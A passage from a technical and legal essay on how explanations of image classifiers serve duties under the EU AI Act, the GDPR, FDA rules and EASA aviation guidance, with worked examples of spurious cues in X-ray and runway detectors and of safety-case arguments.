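In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), which describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, policy makers and end users. It also gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life cycle. A manufacturer could use it to justify giving concept reports to its developers and something simpler to radiologists. However, it is a technical specification, not a harmonised European standard, so following it creates no presumption that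 a product complies with the AI Act.

### When a patient can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

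The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A chest X-ray classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is therefore not covered. If the classifier misses a patient's pneumonia, the patient has no claim under Article 86, although the error could be more serious than many of the decisions the article covers.

Another use of the same network could bring it within Annex III. Doctors also use chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis, so a manufacturer might intend its CNN for screening people at a border on behalf of the immigration authorities. Annex III includes systems that assess "a health risk" posed by someone who wants to enter a member state. If the authorities refused someone entry because of the network's output, that person could ask for an explanation. Annex III also lists systems for emergency patient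 triage and for deciding on eligibility for public healthcare. A tool that sets the order in which an emergency department looks at X-rays might count as triage, but the text does not settle this.

Even where the right applies, the required explanation could be modest. "The software flagged your X-ray, and a doctor confirmed the finding and refused the certificate" describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. On a stricter reading, the flag is one of those main elements, so the person should also learn what it was based on. The phrase "clear and meaningful" supports this reading, because someone who learns only that the software flagged the X-ray has little to dispute.

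The right's start date is also uncertain. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the right already applies. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect before December 2027.

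### Dun & Bradstreet and the problem of pixels

Patients may also have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient.

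According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

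datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, in which the Court also asks for a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court went further than earlier official guidelines. These had said that a company need not disclose its full algorithm. The Court held that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy the duty even if the company did disclose it.

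This rules out some of the most complete explanations. No one knows a large CNN as completely as we know the small network, whose rule is p + q + 2 × max(0, p − q) for each patch, but a person contesting the classification of a photograph would probably not find that rule intelligible. The words "actually applied" also exclude an explanation that is merely plausible, such as one that mentioned only the horse's coat.

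Credit data also suits the Court's suggestion better than pixels do. Each factor in a credit score, such as income or unpaid bills, means something by itself, so the customer can check it, correct it or try to improve it. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, an administrative court in Vienna had held that the customer should receive at least the data behind each factor, the formula for the score and the concrete values.

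For an image, "different data would have changed the result" literally means a statement about pixels. If pixel 1 of the image (2, 1, 0, 3) had been a fifth darker, at 1.6 instead of 2, the small network's score would have fallen from 8 to 6.8, below the 7 needed for "horse", and the verdict would have been different. But nobody can act on this information. Such a statement could be even less helpful for a large CNN, because changes too slight for people to see can alter the verdict on many images.

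A useful equivalent has to vary something the person can recognise. In the small network, replacing the watermark with plain coat lowers the score to 6, so the person can be told that the network would not have recognised a horse without the watermark. For an X-ray, the statement might concern a tag in the corner, a pacemaker or a cloudy area in the left lung. These are concepts or regions, so someone has to choose them and show that the edit changed nothing else that matters.

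The hospital cannot answer this question from a heat map alone, so it would have to edit the image and run the network again. It can do this without seeing the weights. This matters because the duty under the GDPR falls on whoever controls the patient's data, which will often be the hospital rather than the manufacturer.

For most patients, however, the right may not apply. It concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision is not solely automated if a radiologist examines the scan and reaches her own conclusion. The Court narrowed this exclusion in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A hospital that files scans as normal without anyone looking at them would be a borderline case, and so might a hospital whose radiologists almost never overrule the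 network.

### The US position

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software of this kind as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a chest X-ray classifier from the device rules by explaining its decisions better.

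A federal regulation (21 CFR 892.2090) sets requirements for software that helps doctors detect and characterise disease in radiological images. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. It must also plan its performance tests in advance and report the results. Where applicable, the tests include a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the software. This directly measures whether doctors perform better with the software, which is close to what Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to achieve. These requirements do not oblige the manufacturer to explain individual outputs.

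The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts took a similar approach in their 2024 guiding principles on transparency, which call for information on a device's intended use, development and performance, and on its logic "when available". The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting how performance differs between groups of patients. Neither document is binding. Together with the regulation, they suggest that the US currently treats explanations as a possible supplement to test results.

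### One chest X-ray classifier, duty by duty

Suppose the X-ray classifier has learned a spurious cue. Portable scanners print a small tag on each image, and hospitals use these scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The tag therefore predicts pneumonia in the training data without being evidence of it. The manufacturer takes 1,000 tagged scans, uses software to remove the tags and runs the network again. The classification changes on 40 scans, or 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 5.4 per cent.

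For each legal duty, the table lists what an attribution map, a concept report and test results could contribute. The concept report is a global description of what the network's channels detect.

| Duty | Attribution map | Concept report | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | A few examples that illustrate a fault | Part of the "general logic", including a channel that responds to tags | Required: metrics, test reports, accuracy for groups of patients |
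| Instructions for the hospital (Article 13) | Needs its own instructions if the product displays it | The reason for a warning about tags | Required: expected accuracy and what affects it, such as the 4 per cent |
| Oversight by the radiologist (Article 14) | May show that the tag mattered on this scan, but may also encourage over-reliance | What to look out for | Whether radiologists catch more errors with the product's aids |
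| Explanation to the person (Article 86, border screening only) | Hard for a layperson to read | Words for the main elements, such as "a mark on the image" | Whether the flag depended on the mark in this case |
| Information on the logic (GDPR, automated decisions only) | Which part of the image counted, but not why | A recognisable factor in place of pixels | What would have changed the result |
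| FDA requirements for imaging software | Not required | Could add to the description of the algorithm | Required: performance tests and, where applicable, a reader study |

The law explicitly requires only the material in the last column. A manufacturer with thorough tests and honest instructions could plausibly meet every product duty in the table without producing any maps. The experiment with the tags was a test that needed no access to the network's internals.

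But the manufacturer had to suspect the tags before it could remove them. A concept report showing a channel that responds to printed characters, or a group of heat maps with high values in one corner, could have prompted the experiment. If so, the documentation should record both the explanation that raised the suspicion and the test that confirmed it, because the assessor can rely on the test even if the explanation came from an unreliable method.

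A particular patient also can't learn from the 4 per cent figure whether the tag affected the verdict on their own scan. To find out, the hospital would have to remove the tag from that image and run the network again. If the verdict stayed the same, the tag did not decide it alone, although it may still have raised the score. If the verdict changed, the patient would have a specific, understandable reason to ask for another reading.

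The manufacturer will eventually retrain the network on new scans. Under Annex VII, the notified body must assess any change that could affect compliance. Because retraining can change which cues a network uses, the manufacturer would have to repeat the tag experiment and replace the concept report.

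## What a safety case can take from an explanation

The manufacturer removed printed tags from 1,000 X-rays and saw 40 classifications change. An assessor also has to know what that measurement is supposed to prove, and an assurance case puts the reasoning in writing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the facts to the claim.

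Suppose the claim is that tags change the result on at most 6 per cent of tagged scans. The measured 4 per cent supports this only if the 1,000 scans resemble those the hospital will take and the software removed the tags without altering anything else. Each assumption is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how narrower claims support a broader one, and a solution points to the evidence. Context boxes define the terms, for example by specifying which version of the network a claim covers. An assessor can follow the arrows from the top goal down each branch to a document.

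In aviation, rail and nuclear power, safety cases traditionally rest on a specification. Engineers show that each component behaves as its design requires and that they have analysed the hazards. A CNN has no such design to check against, so a manufacturer may want to use an explanation instead. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

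### A pattern for claims about interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable GSN argument with blanks for each product's details. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support this claim, the developer must show that the explanation uses the right method, reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and comes in a format that the audience understands.

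The method must provide the kind of explanation the purpose requires and be faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations with high measured fidelity can mislead, partly because several different explanations may fit the same model equally well.

When an explanation is needed depends on the product. A clinician may need one with every diagnosis, whereas for an autonomous vehicle one may be needed only after an incident. The purpose of explanations also changes over the product's life. They can first expose gaps in the training data, then guide the design, then help to find weaknesses during verification. Once the product is in use, they serve mainly to explain single decisions. Ward and Habli want the safety argument to develop along with the network through these stages.

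Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease with two neural networks. The first network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the second turns that map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can compare the tissue map with the scan before accepting the diagnosis. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's logic is transparent, although nobody has interpreted either network. This supports a fairly narrow claim, because the second network could still base its diagnosis on an irrelevant detail of the tissue map, and the clinician would see a correct map and a plausible diagnosis.

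An explanation can also satisfy every part of the pattern and still show that the product is unsafe. For example, a faithful, readable concept report might reach the assessor on time and reveal that the network relies on watermarks. The developer therefore has to state which safety claim the explanation is meant to support. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards, while another needs to predict the model's behaviour in advance because any accident would be unacceptable.

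### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out in some detail where explanations belong. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2).

Conventional aviation software goes through development assurance, in which engineers work from requirements down to the code. Nobody writes requirements for individual weights, so EASA proposes learning assurance for the parts that a network learns. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model is robust and performs well enough on unseen data. In this W-shaped process, they define the operating conditions, check that the data represent them, train the network and verify it, then implement it on its target hardware and verify it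 again.

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability. It separates explanations for developers, authorities and investigators from those for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

| Objectives | Audience | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Developers, authorities, investigators | Identify who needs explanations and why, then choose and document the methods |
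| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Developers, authorities, investigators | Have the system indicate its confidence, monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence, and record the results |
| EXP-09 | Developers, authorities, investigators | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | End users | Determine which outputs need explaining, and make the explanations clear and useful for judging those outputs |
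| EXP-13 to EXP-16 | End users | Fit the detail and timing to the situation, and let users ask for more |
| EXP-17 | End users | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

Under EXP-02, explanations for developers should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias and support the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA's examples for CNNs include pictures of filters and images that maximise activations as global methods, and local approximations and saliency maps as local ones. The absence of unintended behaviour is the hardest of these aims to support, because saliency maps cannot establish it, however many are produced.

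EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Issue 02 suggests ways to meet most of the end-user objectives but not this one, so an applicant would have to propose its own test of validity.

The system's level determines how much explanation the pilot needs. A display that only outlines the runway would probably count as Level 1A, for which EASA sees no need for explanations beyond existing cockpit design rules. But EASA expects the developer objectives to apply at every level. If an approved function moves to another airport, the applicant has to revisit EXP-03. The recordings under EXP-09 must let investigators reconstruct the inputs and outputs leading up to an accident. Investigators could rerun the network on edited copies of the recorded images, so the aircraft would not have to store heat maps.

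Aviation has five assurance levels, and for now EASA will accept supervised learning only in components below the top two, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine learning has proved compatible with conventional assurance up to the third-highest level, C, in selected applications, including one that classifies runway signs. An automatic landing system that relied entirely on a CNN would probably need a higher level than EASA will accept, however good the explanations.

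Christensen and colleagues study a case in which nobody needs to know how the network reaches its answers. Their network compresses a table that lists the correct collision-avoidance advice for every situation on a fixed grid. They run the network on the whole grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97 per cent of the table right, and the stored corrections supply the rest. Nobody could list the correct answer for every possible photograph of a runway, so a vision system needs other evidence.

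EASA's framework is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation lasted three months, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second NPA was due in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the second NPA will link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

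EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present, and techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals and did not list a second NPA among its recent publications. Issue 02 is therefore still the latest version of the guidance that is not a proposal.

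### The Stanford runway study

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to produce evidence from a network's internal workings. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a picture taken on approach, and other software can calculate the camera's position from those corners. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

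The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite image services, and each source has its own visual style. Valentin and colleagues argue that a network can be assured only if it separates content, such as runway edges and markings, from style, such as haze or colour, and relies mostly on content.

The network divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. To break these descriptions into simpler parts, the researchers used K-SVD, an algorithm that learns a dictionary of directions, which they call atoms. It minimises

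‖Z − DX‖², with at most 8 non-zero numbers in each column of X

Here Z holds the patch descriptions, the columns of D are the 512 atoms, and X holds the strength of each atom in each patch. A sparse autoencoder has the same purpose but uses a penalty instead of K-SVD's fixed limit. The dictionary accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in patches not used to fit it.

The researchers then measured how often each atom was active in each of the four image sources, and calculated the coefficient of variation:

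CV = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates

An atom active on 10, 12, 10 and 8 per cent of patches has a value of 0.14, while one active on 37, 1, 1 and 1 per cent has the same mean but a value of 1.56. The researchers labelled the half of the atoms with the lower values "content" and the other half "style". They displayed the patches that most strongly activated a few content atoms, and these showed runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines.

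To measure how much the network relies on an atom, the researchers multiplied the atom's weight in the final step by its average strength. Content atoms received 82 per cent of the total. A second network, trained from scratch, reached 80 per cent, although its median error was 3.2 pixels compared with 1.9 for the first. The researchers acknowledge that the content share cannot explain why one network performed better. The 82 per cent may also be partly an effect of frequency. A frequently active atom gets a higher reliance score and tends to get a lower coefficient of variation, because the formula for that coefficient divides by the mean rate.

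The last step was a monitor that decides during flight whether to trust a prediction. It calculates the probability that the network has found what it needs:

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise. The limits on b and βⱼ mean that the monitor rejects an image by default and that each active atom can only count towards accepting it. A penalty on the weights removed most atoms. At one setting, 34 of the 512 remained, and 78 per cent of those were content atoms.

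Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on an artificial dataset of crops that contained a runway and crops that left out all four of its corners. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen crop with a runway scored higher than a randomly chosen crop without one 96 per cent of the time. The error rates cannbe worked out from the AUROC alone. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that rejected 99 per cent of the crops without a runway would also reject about 44 per cent of the crops with one.

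The test is good evidence that 34 atoms can distinguish pictures with a runway from pictures without one. The monitor is also supposed to catch pictures in which the runway is visible but the network has missed the features it needs, and the study did not test this. The network's mean error was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, because it did badly on some obscured or partly cropped runways. A more relevant test would check whether the monitor rejects those pictures.

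Valentin and colleagues say the monitor fills a gap in EASA's guidance. They read the guidance as requiring checks on the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. EXP-05 to EXP-07 cover only inputs, outputs and confidence. They take the requirement about the internal representation from the human-factors objectives, so an applicant should ask EASA whether this kind of monitor would satisfy those objectives.

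### Why the researchers replaced the CNN

An earlier system from the same group used a CNN and located runways well. Valentin and colleagues replaced the CNN with a vision transformer in the new study. They argue that each value inside a CNN mixes together information from its whole receptive field, and that methods for interpreting CNNs typically work on the input image instead of the internal values. They expect concepts in a transformer to correspond to directions that a dictionary can recover.

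These reasons do not rule out a CNN. TCAV, CRAFT and FaCT all analyse a CNN's internal values, and its last convolutional layer has a list of channel values at each position, much as a transformer has a list of values for each patch. The transformer's values are summaries too, because attention mixes in information from the whole image. Someone could fit a dictionary to the CNN's values, sort its atoms by image source and train the same kind of monitor. The study did not compare the two architectures, so it provides no evidence that a CNN would fail.

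A manufacturer whose product already contains a CNN can either repeat the analysis on that network, without knowing whether the atoms will be readable, or switch to a transformer and repeat the learning assurance for the new model. The saliency maps and filter pictures that EASA mentions for CNNs would not provide the same evidence as the analysis, because they do not measure how much of the output depends on content.

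### Evidence from road vehicles

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not explain how to argue that a learned component is safe. ISO published a separate specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

Motzkus and colleagues, most of whom worked for the car-parts supplier Continental, have done industrial research on such components. They found that a standard CNN detector, trained on public photographs and not taken from a product, used surfboards and stop signs as evidence for "person". In a safety case, such a finding could refute the claim that a detector ignores a person's surroundings. The researchers call for more debugging before such models go into use.

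They also found that Net2Vec, a method that learns concept vectors from outlined examples, tended to represent larger appearances of a concept. This would be a serious weakness in a runway detector, because a vector for "runway marking" might work on close views but miss distant ones, where the whole runway is only a few pixels wide.

### One claim about a runway detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its CNN, which reports whether a runway is in view, does not depend on spurious cues. Some of the training images come from a map provider that prints a logo in the corner, mostly on pictures of airports.

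The claim needs definitions before anyone can test it. A mark in the corner is not always spurious. About 64 per cent of the pictures in the Stanford study came from airports with parallel runways, so Valentin and colleagues painted a coloured square in the corner to tell the network which runway to find. "Depend" needs a limit as well, because a tiny effect on the score may never change a detection. The argument could look like this:

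| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In the approved operating conditions, the detector does not depend on spurious cues |
| Context | A named version of the network. A cue is spurious if it is not part of a runway, its markings or its lights. The detector depends on a cue if changing it alters the detection in more than 1 image in 1,000 |
| Strategy | Test every suspected cue, and show that the search for suspects was thorough |
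| Cue claim | No listed cue alters the detection too often. Evidence: pairs of images that differ only in the cue |
| Search claim | The list contains every cue that matters. Evidence: attribution maps, concept tests, hybrid analysis and searches for planted cues |
| Service claim | The results still hold for the network in use. Evidence: new tests after retraining, and monitoring of the inputs |

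The small network can illustrate what each kind of evidence contributes. Suppose its class is now "runway", channel A is "runway surface" and channel B is "logo", with the logo in the left patch of (2, 1, 0, 3). The developer finds the fault, sets the logo channel's weight to zero and lowers the detection threshold from 7 to 5, because the runway alone scores 6.

| Evidence | Original network | Repaired network |
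|---|---|---|
| Attribution map: points on the patch with the logo | 5 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Concept test: derivative in the direction of the logo | 2 | 0 |
| Hybrid analysis: points from the logo | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Input change: score after replacing the logo | 6, below the threshold of 7 | 6, above the threshold of 5 |

The attribution map gave the developer a reason to look at the corner, but it cannot show that the repaired network ignores the logo. Half of the points still fall on the patch with the logo, because that patch also contains runway surface. Grouping the maps of many images could show that the corner matters mainly in one provider's pictures, and concept explanation clusters might reveal rarer patterns if someone adapted them to images. Either result would support the search claim by adding to the list of features that the network may wrongly rely on.

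The concept test covers many images at once. If the derivative along the logo direction is zero on all of them, this supports the claim that the network does not respond to the logo through that direction. In a large CNN, the direction depends on the comparison photographs, and the network might also detect the logo through another direction.

Hybrid analysis shows how much the logo contributed to the decision in each picture, so the developer can choose the most affected pictures for editing. If the logo contributes nothing in thousands of pictures, that also supports the cue claim. But the result depends on the propagation rules and on the assumption that only the chosen channels respond to logos.

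Only changing the input measures dependence as the context defines it. If the detection was the same for both pictures in each of 3,000 independent pairs, the manufacturer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the logo alters fewer than 1 in 1,000 detections. This conclusion would apply only to logos and pictures like those in the test.

EASA's September paper is another reason to give the input test the most weight. EASA argues that an AI-based tool should undergo qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying that output. A language model used to name concepts could fall under this principle. If the manufacturer uses the names only to decide what to test, the tests can verify each cue on the model's list but cannot reveal cues missing from it.

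### The cue that nobody listed

The repaired network no longer depends on the logo, but the main claim is false. The network's score is now the sum of the four pixels, so a bright cloud, (3, 3, 3, 3), scores 12 and is classified as a runway. The channel that the developer named "runway surface" responds to any brightness. Every number in the table is correct, but the list did not include brightness.

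Activation maximisation could have given the developer a hint, because the patch that activates this channel most strongly is uniformly white. Ordinary tests on pictures of clouds would also have exposed the fault. But someone would first have had to doubt the channel's name or think of testing clouds.

The search claim is therefore still the weakest part of the argument, even with all four kinds of evidence. The manufacturer can estimate how much its search misses by planting cues. Suppose analysts examine 30 networks, each with one planted cue they do not know about, and find 24 of the cues, or 80 per cent. If the same kind of search found four cues in the real detector, there are probably about five in total (4 / 0.8 = 5), with one still to be found. But with only 30 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 61 to 92 per cent.

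The estimate also assumes that natural cues are as easy to find as planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues found a blurred background much harder to reveal than a visible tag, so a study that planted only logos would make the search look more thorough than it is. The planted cues should include haze, brightness and the angle of the sun.

EASA accepts that developers may not be able to show well enough how a network works, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. A monitor built from the network's own features would not help with the cloud, which activates the "runway surface" feature just as a real runway does. A check that does not use the network, such as comparing the runway's apparent position with satellite navigation data and an airport map, might reject the cloud.
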